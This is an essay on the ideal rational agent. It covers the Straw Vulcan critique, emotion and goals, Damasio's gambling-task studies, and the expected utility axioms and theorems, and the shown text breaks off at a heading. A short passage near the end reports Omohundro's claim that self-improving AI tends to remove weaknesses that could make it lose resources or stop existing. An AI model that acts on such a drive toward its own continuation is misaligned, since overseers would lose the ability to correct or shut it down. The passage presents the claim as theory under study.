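# The Ideal Rational Agent and Its Goals: Expected Utility and the Claim That a Rational Mind Aims Only at Rationality

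## Two meanings of rationality, and the picture of the unfeeling reasoner

The ideal rational agent is an imagined thinker who makes no mistakes in forming beliefs or choosing what to do. Philosophers, economists and statisticians use it as a standard. Decision theory, the study of which choices are rational, usually describes this agent as maximising expected utility, which means roughly that it picks the option with the best results on average, judged by its own goals. Those goals can be almost anything. Fiction has made a different picture familiar, of a reasoner so rational that it has no feelings and wants nothing, or nothing but rationality itself. The two pictures conflict over goals partly because the word "rational" has two meanings.

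### Beliefs, choices and goals

Nora wants to spend Saturday with her sister, who lives two hours away by train. The bus to the station has run late on seven of the last ten Saturdays, and a late bus would make her miss the train, so she calls a taxi. Her *credence* that the bus will be late, her degree of belief on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 0.7. She prefers the taxi to the bus, and the bus to staying at home. A *preference* is a ranking of options, and theorists write its basic form as "A is at least as good as B". Seeing her sister is a *final goal*, something Nora wants for its own sake. Catching the train is an *instrumental goal*, something she wants only as a means to another goal, and she would drop it if her sister turned up at the door.

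*Epistemic rationality* is forming beliefs as the evidence supports. The philosopher Thomas Kelly, whose definitions appear in the course handout *Against Epistemic Teleology, Pt. 1* (2011), defines it as believing what one's evidence strongly supports and not believing what it makes improbable. Nora would fail this standard if she set her credence at 0.1 because she dislikes paying for taxis, even if the bus then came on time.

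*Instrumental rationality* is choosing effective means to whatever goals one has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) says that someone shows it "insofar as she adopts suitable means to her ends". Suppose Nora wants above all to see her sister, expects the bus to be late, and can easily afford a taxi. If she waits at the bus stop anyway, she fails to be instrumentally rational.

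A choice can meet the instrumental standard and still end badly. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a woman who wants a gin and tonic mixes one from a bottle that, unknown to her, holds petrol. Her desire, belief and action fit together, though nobody who knew the facts would advise her to drink. The standard is also hard to state exactly. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, points out that someone who decides to give up smoking and takes no steps towards it is plainly irrational. But the standard can't be that people ought always to take the means to their ends, since, as Way adds, they ought not to take means that would be wicked or crazy.

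True beliefs usually help people get what they want, so a belief that is rational in one sense is usually rational in the other, but the two can conflict. Suppose Nora's sister is planning a surprise party, and Nora, who loves surprises, sees the order for the cake. Her evidence supports believing there will be a party, but her day would go better if she didn't believe it. Cases like this are a problem for what Kelly calls the instrumentalist conception of epistemic rationality, on which believing well is simply taking good means to one's cognitive goals, because the cake order is evidence of a party whether or not Nora wants to know.

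### The straw Vulcan

In the television series Star Trek, the Vulcans are an alien people who try to live by logic and suppress their emotions. Mr Spock, first officer of the starship Enterprise, has a Vulcan father and a human mother. The term "straw Vulcan" comes from *Straw Vulcan*, an entry on TV Tropes, a website that catalogues recurring devices in fiction. It plays on "straw man", a weak version of an opponent's view set up to be easily refuted. Usually, characters who think "logically" cannot solve a problem, someone with ordinary human feeling solves it, and the audience learns that emotion beats logic. TV Tropes reserves the label for stories that blame logical thinking itself, and doesn't apply it just because a logical character is bad at predicting people.

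Julia Galef, co-host of the podcast Rationally Speaking, borrowed the term "Straw Vulcan" for a 2011 talk at Skepticon, a conference of sceptics. The post *Communicating rationality to the public* (2011) contains the transcript. Galef attributes five principles to the Straw Vulcan and argues that anyone who followed any one of them would fail at epistemic rationality, instrumental rationality, or both.

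The first principle is that being rational means expecting everyone else to be rational too. In the 1967 episode "The Galileo Seven", Spock's shuttle crashes on a planet whose inhabitants may be hostile. He stages a show of superior weapons, expecting them to see that they are outmatched and stay away, but they get angry and attack. Spock calls the reaction "most illogical", and the ship's doctor, McCoy, replies that anyone with feeling could have predicted it. Galef agrees with McCoy that the attack was predictable, but disagrees with the moral he draws. Spock has had years of evidence that other people are not perfectly rational. Ignoring that evidence is bad epistemic practice, and plans that assume perfect rationality will keep failing.

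Another mistaken rule is that a rational person never decides before all the information is in. *Why Spock is Not Rational*, a chapter of an online book that retells part of the talk, traces the talk's example to "The Immunity Syndrome" (1968), in which a vast black shape appears in front of the Enterprise and Spock declines to offer any analysis because he has too little data. Gathering information can take money or time or be dangerous, and a rational agent weighs these drawbacks against the likely benefit of the information. Galef compares this to buying lunch, where it is worth paying an extra dollar for a much better sandwich but not $300 for a slightly better one. She finds the same mistake in the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's description of a "rational" man who researched the probable consequences of marrying each candidate for so many years that the one he finally chose had married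 somebody else. A man who really wanted the best outcome would have taken the delay into account.

The third principle forbids relying on intuition. In "Charlie X" (1966) Captain Kirk checkmates Spock at three-dimensional chess, and Spock concedes that Kirk's "illogical approach" has its advantages on occasion. Psychologists distinguish a fast, automatic way of thinking, System 1, from a slow, deliberate one, System 2. System 1 leads to characteristic errors. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs ten cents. It costs five, and by Galef's account half of a class at Princeton got it wrong. But a chess master who has played thousands of games can see mate in three at a glance, and he would be foolish to distrust that intuition when time is short.

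Kirk's play in the chess game is rational if he had good grounds to expect it to win. *Why Spock is Not Rational* makes a stronger claim, that whatever makes you win cannot be irrational from the point of view of winning. But a blunder that wins because the opponent fails to notice it is still a blunder. TV Tropes describes the same confusion in a stock straw Vulcan plot, where the emotional character's hopeless plan works by sheer luck and the story counts it as a victory for emotion. Without the requirement of good grounds, "rational" would just mean "successful", and the reply that straw Vulcans fail only because they are not really rational would be true merely by definition.

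### Does a reasoner need feelings to have goals?

The fourth principle is that being rational means having no emotions, and Galef spends longest on it. In her clip, Spock believes that Kirk is dead and is about to resign his commission when Kirk walks in behind him. Spock grins, shouts his friend's name, then composes himself and remarks that the captain seems uninjured. His gladness is not a mistake under either meaning of rationality, though the scene presents the grin as a lapse. *Rationality*, a set of summaries of essays by the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, states that a rational belief that something good has happened leads to rational happiness, and that it is a mistake to let feelings change one's beliefs about events those feelings do not affect.

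Fans have objected that the label is unfair to Vulcans. *On Straw Vulcan Rationality*, a half-joking essay, describes Vulcans as having stronger and more violent emotions than humans, which they learned to master after their wars nearly destroyed their planet. Only an extreme ritual aims to remove emotion altogether, and on the essay's reading the wisest Vulcans reject it. One reader replied that if a Vulcan's feelings never affect anything he does, mastering them is no different from not having them. The exchange helps distinguish controlling emotion from lacking it, and only a mind that lacks emotion raises a difficulty about goals.

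Galef grants the Vulcans a good deal. Angry people lash out when it will not help them, anxious people overestimate risks, and people who feel they have no control see patterns in random data. What she attacks is a gap in Spock's model of a decision, in which a goal comes in at one end, reason works out how to reach it, and emotion can only interfere. Where does the goal come from? Her answer makes an argument in five steps:

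1. To have a goal is to care about some outcomes more than others.
2. Caring about outcomes comes from emotion.
3. So a being with no emotions would have no goals, and however well it reasoned it would never have a reason to do anything.
4. Wanting to be rational is itself a goal, since it means caring more about having the truth than about being ignorant.
5. So even wanting to be rational requires emotion.

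If this argument is sound, the unfeeling reasoner of fiction is impossible, because a mind without feeling could not want to reason well. The argument derives from David Hume, who held that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It depends mainly on the second step. The first step is close to a definition, and the fourth follows from it.

In the discussion under the transcript, Vladimir Nesov attacked Galef's claim that goals depend on emotion. He accepted that emotions do much to determine human goals, but denied that a goal must by definition come from an emotion. He argued that even human goals don't have to work through emotion, since people sometimes act on a belief about what they should do against everything they feel like doing. He wrote that the opposite view leads people to claim that an artificial intelligence without emotions would just sit there. The transcriber answered that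 the talk was obviously about human beings. Galef came close to conceding the point. When asked which of eight readings of her claim she had meant, she chose one restricted to humans, and she relabelled her diagrams as models of "ideal human" decision-making.

A defender of the second step could stretch the word "emotion" to cover any inner state that ranks outcomes and steers behaviour. A chess program, which scores positions and plays towards the high-scoring ones, would then have emotions, and the step would be only trivially true. If "emotion" keeps its ordinary sense, which involves joy, fear and a racing heart, the chess program is at least an apparent counterexample, and the defender must explain why its steady pursuit of checkmate is not the pursuit of a goal. On either reading, an unfeeling reasoner remains possible. The argument's first and fourth steps do establish the more modest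 conclusion that a mind that wants to be rational must prefer some outcomes to others, and that a mind with no preferences would have no use for its reasoning.

Galef gives reason, as well as emotion, a role in setting goals. The economist's model of a rational actor takes desires as given and covers only how to satisfy them, while her revision lets people reason about the desires too. An emotion can rest on a false belief. If a woman is angry with her husband for not asking about her presentation at work, then realises she never told him it mattered, Galef calls her anger epistemically irrational. An emotion can also be instrumentally irrational, as spite or jealousy is when it makes a person miserable and changes nothing. Desires can conflict, so someone who wants both to tell the truth and to be liked has to decide which matters more. People can also change what they feel. Patients in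 cognitive therapy write down the thought behind a bad mood and ask what evidence supports it, and a person who wishes to be more compassionate can practise imagining himself in a refugee's place.

In all these cases, reason works from something else the person already believes or wants. The anger goes away because it rested on a false belief, and the spite because it obstructs other goals. Galef says that you can't be wrong about what you want. Her revised agent therefore has more consistent and better informed goals than Spock's critics do, but reason did not create any of them. Nesov complained that even the revision left personal emotion as the source of purpose, with some exceptions.

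### Damasio's patients and the card game

Galef also claims that people need emotion to weigh their options, even when their goals are settled. Her evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a part of the frontal lobes above the eye sockets. As one of these patients was leaving, Damasio offered him a pen or a wallet. The man sat for about twenty minutes, took the wallet, went home, and left a message asking whether he could come back the next day for the pen instead.

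A patient known as E.V.R. lost this region on both sides of the brain after a tumour. *Insensitivity to future consequences following damage to human prefrontal cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) reports that he had a sound memory and perfect scores on a standard card-sorting test, and could solve social problems and ethical dilemmas as well as anyone when an examiner described them to him. But in his own life he kept deciding against his interests and did not learn from the results. Damasio's *somatic marker hypothesis* explains this by proposing that bodily reactions, or the brain's simulation of them, tag each option as promising or bad, which narrows a complicated choice to the few options that deserve full thought (Dunn, Dalgleish and Lawrence, 2006, *The somatic marker hypothesis*). On this account, a patient without these tags must reason through every option, and in uncertain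 situations he either dithers or picks something that other people would have dismissed at once.

Bechara and colleagues invented a game, now called the Iowa gambling task, to detect the problem in a laboratory. The player gets a $2,000 loan of play money and four decks of cards, and is told to make as much profit as possible. The player wins some money on every card, but some cards also carry a penalty. The player does not know the schedule of wins and penalties, or that the game will stop after 100 cards.

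| Deck | Win on each card | Penalties in ten cards | Net result over ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | Loss of $250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | Gain of $250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | Gain of $250 |

The 44 healthy players tried all the decks, at first preferred A and B, and gradually moved to C and D. Six patients with damage like E.V.R.'s kept going back to A and B. Nine people with damage elsewhere in the brain played like the healthy group, so brain injury in general was not the cause. E.V.R. retook the test a month later, a day after that, and six months later, and never improved, whereas healthy players did. Bechara and colleagues called the condition "myopia" for the future. In a variant with immediate penalties and delayed rewards, the patients again chose according to the immediate outcome, which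 was evidence against the idea that they simply craved rewards or could not feel losses.

The link to emotion came from later experiments in the same laboratory, which Dunn and colleagues review. In 1996 the Iowa group measured the skin's sweat response in seven patients and twelve healthy players. Both groups reacted to wins and losses as they happened, but only the healthy players began to react before drawing a card, and they reacted more strongly before drawing from a bad deck. In 1997 the researchers interrupted ten healthy players every ten cards to ask what they thought was going on. The players' anticipatory reactions and their shift towards good decks started before they could explain the game. Three of the six patients in this study worked out which decks were bad but continued to choose badly.

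Conscious knowledge was enough to explain this good play, though it looks like feeling guiding people to good choices ahead of thought. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, suspected that the healthy players knew more than the open-ended questions had brought out. They had 20 students play with the original questions and 20 with a detailed questionnaire, which asked them to rate each deck and estimate its wins and losses. At every stage, most of the students who got the questionnaire could identify a deck that their own experience so far favoured. Almost everyone who chose well could also say why, and the students' answers were more reliable than their choices.

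The patients' failure also has a rival explanation, which is that they had trouble unlearning an early preference for the $100 decks. Those decks look excellent at first because their heavy losses come late. Maia and McClelland cite experiments by Fellows and Farah, who found that patients with this damage have trouble switching when rewards reverse, and that such patients played about as well as healthy people once the cards were reordered to remove the early advantage. The skin responses are also ambiguous. Tomb and colleagues altered the game so that the *good* decks had the more variable payoffs, and players then sweated more before choosing those, which suggests they were reacting to uncertainty rather than to bad decks. Damasio's group replied that the body might have been marking the good decks as good, but if the signal rises for both good and bad decks, a player cannot use it alone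 to choose between them.

Maia and McClelland studied no patients and measured no skin responses, and they did not claim to have refuted Damasio. Dunn and colleagues reached a similar view after a much wider survey. They found reasonable support for the brain regions Damasio proposed but little evidence that signals from the body cause good play, and they concluded that the hypothesis needed more support to remain tenable.

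This dispute matters less to the argument about goals than Galef's use of it suggests. Even on Damasio's reading, the patients had goals. They played for profit, reacted to gains and losses, and avoided a deck for a while after losing heavily on it, but they could not turn what they knew into a steady policy. This is evidence about how people get from goals to choices, and perhaps about how much emotion helps them do so. It does not show that caring about an outcome has to come from emotion, least of all in a mind built differently from ours.

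### Valuing only what one can measure

The fifth principle is that being rational means valuing only quantifiable things, such as money, efficiency or productivity. When McCoy teases Spock about the grin, Spock explains it as "quite logical relief" that Starfleet still has a highly proficient captain. Under this principle, he can admit to satisfaction about staffing but not to joy that his friend survived. In "This Side of Paradise", the spores of an alien flower make Spock fall in love and look for dragons in the clouds. He says he could always have explained exactly why a rainbow appears but had never considered its beauty. After Kirk cures him, Spock says he had been happy for the first time in his life.

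Galef guesses that the idea comes from economics, where money often stands in for whatever people want because they can exchange it for many other things. She says no economist in his right mind thinks money is valuable in itself. She also found the confusion outside fiction. A commenter on a message board illustrated excessive rationality with two men in a car. One wants to take the road with the scenery and the historical site, while the other insists on the road that is 0.2 miles shorter and saves 0.015 litres of fuel. A friend told Galef she was trying to be "less rational", by which the friend meant enjoying sunsets and worrying less about her career.

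The mistake is to treat an instrumental goal as a final one. If Nora chose the cheapest ticket to a town where she knew nobody, she would save money but defeat the purpose of her trip. A choice is efficient only relative to some goal, and the man with the fuel figures has not said why he wants to reach his destination.

Still, Galef overstates her case when she says that productivity makes no sense as a value in itself. She had defined instrumental rationality as the pursuit of one's goals "whatever they are", and that definition has no clause excluding a person who wants productivity for its own sake and would give up friends and sunsets to get it. Such a person would be strange, and probably unhappy. To call him irrational as well, one needs a further principle about which final goals a rational mind may have, and neither of the two meanings of rationality contains one. The same holds for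 a mind that cares about nothing but its own rationality, and for that mind there is also some doubt about what the description means. "A rational mind has no goal beyond rationality" has at least four readings:

1. It wants only truth: its one final goal is to have accurate beliefs.
2. It wants nothing except to be rational: its one final goal is to think and choose as rationality demands.
3. It has only the goals reason requires: it pursues whatever ends reason demands of every thinker, and no others.
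4. It wants only more intelligence: its one final goal is to become better at reasoning.

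## Expected utility: the axioms, the theorem and what they leave open

The ideal agent of decision theory fits none of these four readings, because the theory does not specify the agent's final goals. The theory requires the agent to maximise *expected utility*, the average of the utilities of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A *utility function* assigns these utilities to outcomes to represent the agent's preferences. The main argument for this requirement is a mathematical proof that an agent whose preferences follow four rules already ranks options by expected utility.

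### From expected money to expected utility

The idea of averaging possible outcomes began with gambling. In 1654 Blaise Pascal wrote to Pierre Fermat about how to divide the stakes of a game that ends early. He proposed giving each player the average of what he might have won, weighted by the chances. Buchak explains in *Decision Theory* that this rule gives poor advice when applied to money. A sure dollar and an even chance of two dollars have the same average value, but nobody should stake her last dollar on the gamble if losing means going without food. In 1738 Daniel Bernoulli proposed averaging the satisfaction money brings instead, which grows more slowly as people get richer. A rich man might sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for a ticket with a 50% chance of winning 20,000, but a pauper would be foolish to. Bernoulli gave everyone the same utility function, the logarithm of total wealth.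 Modern theorists let each agent have its own utility function, which can cover outcomes of any kind.

For an option *a* with possible outcomes o₁ to oₙ, the formula is:

EU(a) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₙu(oₙ)

Here p₁ is the probability of outcome o₁ if the agent chooses *a*, and u(o₁) is the utility of that outcome.

Nora's choice between the bus and the taxi has three outcomes. In A she catches the train and still has her taxi fare. In B she catches it but has spent the fare. In C she misses the train. Suppose their utilities are 1, 0.7 and 0, and that the taxi is sure to arrive in time. Her credence that the bus will be punctual is 0.3, so the bus has an expected utility of 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0 = 0.3. The taxi has 0.7, and she should take it. (That 0.7 is also her credence in a late bus is a coincidence.)

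The order of the outcomes isn't enough to determine which option Nora should choose. If she hated spending money and B had a utility of only 0.2, she would still rank A above B and B above C, but the bus would now have the higher expected utility, 0.3 to 0.2. So the utilities have to reflect how far apart the outcomes are, and it is not obvious where Nora would get that information.

The agent also does not need to calculate expected utilities. In *Decision Theory*, Thoma distinguishes using the theory to judge a choice from using it to make one. The theory could be a good standard but a bad guide if most people calculate poorly and do better with rules of thumb.

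An old argument for choosing by the average is that doing so gives the best results in the long run. If Nora faced the same choice on a thousand Saturdays, her average result would almost certainly be close to the expected one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* lists several weaknesses in this argument, including that people choose a career or a spouse only a few times, and that repeated trials may affect one another, as when a failed course of antibiotics makes the next course more likely to fail. *On expected utility* (Carlsmith 2022) gives the example of a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving a thousand. If every life counts equally, the gamble has the higher expected utility because it saves ten lives on average, yet it will probably save nobody. The long-run argument doesn't help someone who faces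 that choice only once. According to Buchak, such arguments have fallen out of favour, and theorists now argue from axioms about preferences instead.

### The four axioms

A *representation theorem* is a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the best-known one in 1944. It concerns preferences between *lotteries*, which yield outcomes with known probabilities. In the usual notation, X ≽ Y means that the agent considers X at least as good as Y, X ≻ Y that it prefers X to Y, and X ∼ Y that it is indifferent between them. The expression pX + (1 − p)Y stands for a lottery that yields X with probability p and otherwise Y. An outcome can itself be a lottery, but only the overall chances matter, not the number of draws.

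*Completeness* requires the agent to have a view about every pair of options:

X ≽ Y, or Y ≽ X, or both.

Nora can easily compare the taxi with the bus, but it is much less clear how she should compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015). If a preference is only a disposition to choose, the axiom holds automatically, since she will end up choosing something. But most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains choices, and a person may not have formed one. Carlsmith defends the axiom by imagining that God settles every comparison you decline to make by throwing the two options to his dog, Fido, and picking the one Fido drools on more. There seems little reason to leave the choice to Fido. This is a good reason to make up one's mind when a choice comes, but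 a weaker reason to think that a rational person already has a ranking of everything.

*Transitivity* rules out going round in circles:

If X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

Carlsmith's example of a violation is someone who prefers puppies to flowers, flowers to mud, and mud to puppies. No utility function can represent her preferences, because the number for puppies would have to be higher than itself. She may also be open to a *money pump*, a series of trades that she would accept one by one but that would leave her with less than she could have kept.

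The axiom of *continuity* makes it possible to measure one outcome against two others:

If X ≽ Y ≽ Z, then there is a probability p such that Y ∼ pX + (1 − p)Z.

For Nora, there must be some chance of a punctual bus at which she would not mind whether she took the bus or the taxi. Many people reject the axiom when Z is terrible. They say they would not accept any chance of dying, however small, for ten dollars. The Stanford Encyclopedia replies that the same people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, despite a tiny risk of being run over. That seems right for ordinary goods, but it doesn't cover every case. Carlsmith notes that someone who values heaven infinitely, and biscuits and mud only finitely, would give up a guaranteed biscuit for any chance of heaven, even if she would otherwise get mud, so no probability would make her indifferent.

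*Independence* lets the agent ignore whatever two lotteries have in common:

For any Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≽ Y if and only if pX + (1 − p)Z ≽ pY + (1 − p)Z.

Suppose God will toss a coin to decide which world to create. On heads he makes a world of flowers, and on tails he makes a world of puppies or a world of mud, whichever you choose. If you would choose puppies after seeing tails, you should also choose puppies when he asks before the toss. Your opinion of flowers shouldn't affect the choice, because heads brings flowers either way. This principle, independence, is hard to deny in the abstract, but many thoughtful people violate it in a pair of choices that the economist Maurice Allais devised in the 1950s, and some philosophers think they are entitled to.

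### How the theorem builds a scale

The theorem covers any finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them. An agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for all lotteries X and Y:

X ≽ Y exactly when EU(X) ≥ EU(Y).

Wei's *Measure of Morality* (2026) gives a full proof in about two pages, and Carlsmith gives an informal one. Both proofs measure each outcome by the gamble the agent would accept in exchange for it.

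Nora's best outcome is A and her worst is C, so we can set u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0. Suppose she can have either B for certain or a lottery between A and C. If the lottery is almost sure to yield A, she will take it, and if it is almost sure to yield C, she will keep B. By continuity, she is indifferent at some chance of A in between. If that chance is 70%, B has a utility of 0.7. An even chance of A or C has a utility of 0.5, so she should prefer B to it.

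The axioms guarantee that Nora prefers B to an even chance of A or C. We can represent a 70% chance of A and a 50% chance of A, with C otherwise, as two lotteries of a hundred numbered tickets each. We can number the tickets so that fifty yield A in both lotteries, thirty yield C in both, and the other twenty yield A in the 70% lottery and C in the 50% lottery. By independence, Nora's preference between the lotteries depends only on those twenty tickets, and since she prefers A to C, she prefers the 70% lottery. The same argument applies to any two chances of A, so she always prefers the higher one. She is indifferent between B and the 70% lottery, so by transitivity she prefers B to the 50% lottery. B also has only one utility, because she could not be indifferent between B and two different chances of A.

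We still need to show that she values more complicated lotteries at their average. Let D be a Saturday at home, and suppose Nora is indifferent between D and a 20% chance of A, with C otherwise. If she is offered a coin toss between B and D, then by independence she can replace each with the lottery she finds equally good. This gives a two-stage gamble whose only prizes are A and C. The total chance of A is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.45, which is also the value the expected utility formula gives for the coin toss.

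Any lottery reduces in this way to a chance of A equal to its expected utility. Nora ranks those chances by size, so she ranks all lotteries by expected utility. The averaging follows from independence and the ordinary arithmetic of compound chances, rather than from an assumption about how to treat risk. People who want to avoid the conclusion therefore usually challenge independence.

The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Had Nora's scale put C at 20 and A at 120, B would have been at 90, still 70% of the way from C to A. The bus would then have an expected utility of 50 and the taxi 90, and she would still take the taxi. In general, if u represents an agent's preferences, so does any function au + b in which a is positive, and no others do. Temperature scales are similar in that Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in their zero and in the size of a degree. Saying that one outcome has twice the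 utility of another is therefore meaningless, but we can still say that the gap between B and C is more than twice the gap between A and B. The construction also needs A to be better than C, so it gives no scale for an agent indifferent to everything.

We also cannot compare Nora's numbers with somebody else's. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that two people may agree on every choice between lotteries even though one thinks the best outcome is wonderful and the other thinks it is only the least bad.

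### Savage's and Jeffrey's versions

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's agent knows the odds, as a roulette player does, but Nora has only her own estimate from ten Saturdays. In a 1954 book, the statistician Leonard Savage removed the need for known odds by deriving both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences. His agent chooses among *acts*, each of which leads to an outcome that depends on the state of the world. In his example, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing if it is rotten. Savage defined "more likely" in terms of bets. If Nora would rather have a £50 prize that pays out if the bus is late than one that pays out if it is on time, then she considers lateness more likely. One of his axioms requires that the size of the prize make no difference to which event she would rather bet on. From these and his other axioms he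 proved that exactly one probability function fits the agent's preferences, together with a utility function that is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. His theorem requires the agent to have preferences about acts that nobody could perform. For every outcome there has to be an act that produces it in every state of the world, so if universal bliss is an outcome, some act must bring it about even in a state where a meteor has wiped out humanity.

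The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided such acts in 1965 by giving both probabilities and utilities to *propositions*, including propositions about what the agent will do. He treated the utility of a proposition as its value as news, so Nora asks how glad she would be to learn that she takes the taxi. The weights in her average are the probabilities of the states given that she takes it. Jeffrey assumed less than Savage, so less follows from his axioms. More than one probability function can fit the same preferences, and these functions may even differ on which of two propositions is more likely. News value also fails to distinguish causing a good outcome from being a sign of it. In Newcomb's problem, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if she foresaw that you would leave the open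 one. Learning that you take only the closed box would be better news, even though its contents are already settled and taking both would get you $1,000 more. Causal decision theorists responded by changing the weights to reflect only what an act would bring about.

These disputes are about the probabilities far more than the goals. In all three versions, the utilities come from the agent's own preferences, whatever they are.

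### Two interpretations of utility

Suppose Nora satisfies all the axioms. Buchak describes two views of what utility is, and they differ on what it means to add that she maximises expected utility.

On the view she calls *formalism*, utility is a convenient summary of preferences. B's utility of 0.7 means that Nora would exchange B for any chance of A above 70%, not that anything in her head has that value. Saying that Nora maximises expected utility means only that some utility function fits her preferences, which by the theorem is equivalent to saying that they obey the axioms. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026), a survey for mathematicians, uses wording that fits this view when it says that the preferences behave "as if" they maximised an expectation. Formalists can't explain Nora's call to the taxi firm by its higher expected utility, because they derive the utilities from preferences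 like her preference for calling.

On the view Buchak calls *psychological realism*, utility is something real in the mind, such as the strength of a desire. Saying that Nora maximises expected utility is then a substantial claim about her psychology. It means that she wants the outcomes to certain degrees, and that her preferences between options follow the average of those degrees, weighted by her credences. This could explain the phone call, but it could also be false of someone who satisfies every axiom. Suppose Nora's desire for B is nine-tenths of the way from C to A, but she likes gambling and will give up B for a 75% chance of A. If this taste is regular enough, a function with B at 0.7 will fit all her preferences. A formalist will then say that she maximises expected utility. A realist who measures desire independently of preference will reply that the function whose average she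 maximises doesn't match the strengths of her desires. *Functionalism* is a middle position, on which the strength of a desire consists at least partly in its effect on preferences but is still real.

The difference matters for what the theorem can prove. The Stanford Encyclopedia sets out the argument from the theorem to expected utility in three premises:

1. The axioms are requirements of rational preference.
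2. Anyone whose preferences obey the axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility.
3. Anyone who can be represented in this way really does maximise expected utility.

Only the second premise is mathematical. Several philosophers, among them Jean Hampton and Lyle Zynda, have attacked the third because the same preferences also fit other descriptions, and it needs to be shown why the expected utility description is the true one. One can instead represent the same agent as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and as following some rule other than maximising expected utility. This objection doesn't affect formalists, who think that maximising expected utility is nothing more than fitting the description. But their conclusion, that a rational agent maximises expected utility, then adds nothing to the first premise, so any reason to accept it has to come from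 the axioms themselves. Realists draw a stronger conclusion, that a rational agent's preferences follow the strengths of its desires, and they need an argument for it beyond the theorem.

Similarly, Nora could obey the axioms without being instrumentally rational, because her preferences could be consistent and still not favour the means to what she most deeply wants. Buchak answers that consistency is at least a check on means-end reasoning. Nora has failed to connect means with ends if she doesn't prefer an option that gives her a result at least as good as another's in every state of the world, and a better one in some state she thinks possible.

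### The pattern of preferences and their content

The theorem holds in both directions, and the less discussed direction is the one that bears on goals. If an agent assigns a number to each outcome in a finite list, however perverse the assignment, and ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. They are complete and transitive because any two averages are either equal or one is larger, and the order of numbers never goes in a circle. They are continuous because the average passes through every value between the worse prize and the better one as the odds improve. They satisfy independence because mixing two lotteries with the same third one shrinks the gap between their averages without reversing it.

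So a saint, a miser and a collector of paperclips can all be flawless maximisers of expected utility:

| Outcome | Saint | Miser | Collector |
|---|---|---|---|
| A village gets a clean well | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The agent gets £1,000 to lock away | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| The agent gets a warehouse full of paperclips | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |

Each of them can choose either the £1,000 or a coin toss that gives the well on heads and the paperclips on tails. The toss has an expected utility of 0.5 for the saint, 0.15 for the miser and 0.5 for the collector. The miser takes the money, and the other two take the toss. Under the axioms, none of the three is more rational than the others. A mind that wanted only truth could be represented in the same way, with a utility for each outcome based on how accurate its beliefs would be.

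The theory therefore requires neither selfishness nor generosity. A parent who would die to save her child can satisfy it. Philosophers often call this feature "Humean", because Hume thought that no desire can be contrary to reason, not even a preference for the destruction of the whole world over a scratch on one's finger. But the axioms don't commit anyone to Hume's view. Buchak compares them to the rules of logic, which we can use to check whether beliefs are consistent with one another, but not whether they are reasonable. Someone who thinks the collector's goal is irrational can accept all four axioms but, as Thoma writes, will regard expected utility theory as incomplete.

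The axioms restrict a pattern of preferences only once somebody has decided what counts as the same outcome. In an example of John Broome's that Carlsmith retells, a traveller prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying would be cowardly. He also prefers Rome to mountaineering, and home to Rome because he dislikes holidays. These preferences look circular, but there are four outcomes and no circle if staying at home after refusing the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home after refusing Rome. That distinction is reasonable enough, because a person might care about cowardice. But as Thoma explains, anyone can use the same device to excuse any circle. A man who pays to swap an apple for an orange, the orange for a pear and the pear for the original apple can insist that an apple at noon and an apple at five past are different outcomes.

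Carlsmith responds by asking whether the man really does like the later apple better. If he doesn't, he has made a mistake, however he describes it. This treats a person's preferences as facts that he can describe wrongly. Broome instead proposes *rational requirements of indifference*, which forbid a rational agent to prefer one outcome to another when the difference between them could not justify a preference. His proposal slightly restricts what a rational agent may care about. It would presumably rule out a preference for apples at five past noon, but it gives no obvious reason to object to the miser.

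## Whether agents that do not maximise expected utility can be exploited

The representation theorem describes an agent that obeys the axioms, but doesn't give a reason to obey them. A popular argument for obeying them is that an agent whose preferences violate them will accept some series of trades or bets that leaves it worse off by its own standards. If so, anyone who wants anything at all has a reason to maximise expected utility, even someone who finds the independence axiom unconvincing.

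The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro used this idea to predict the behaviour of machines. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improvement pushes artificial systems towards the economist's rational agent. In a talk on the website Self-Aware Systems (2007), he said that this happens whether a system starts out as a neural network, an evolutionary algorithm or a theorem-prover, because as it improves itself, it tries to remove any weakness that could make it lose resources or stop existing. Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the same reasoning to human decisions in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017).

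A strategy is *dominated* if some other available strategy is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. With that term, the argument is short:

1. If an agent's preferences do not fit expected utility, there is some situation in which it will follow a dominated strategy.
2. A rational agent does not follow dominated strategies.
3. So a rational agent's preferences fit expected utility.

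Replacing "rational agent" with "sufficiently advanced AI system" gives Omohundro's prediction. Both versions depend on the first premise, and most of the dispute is about whether anyone has proved it.

### Paying to go in circles

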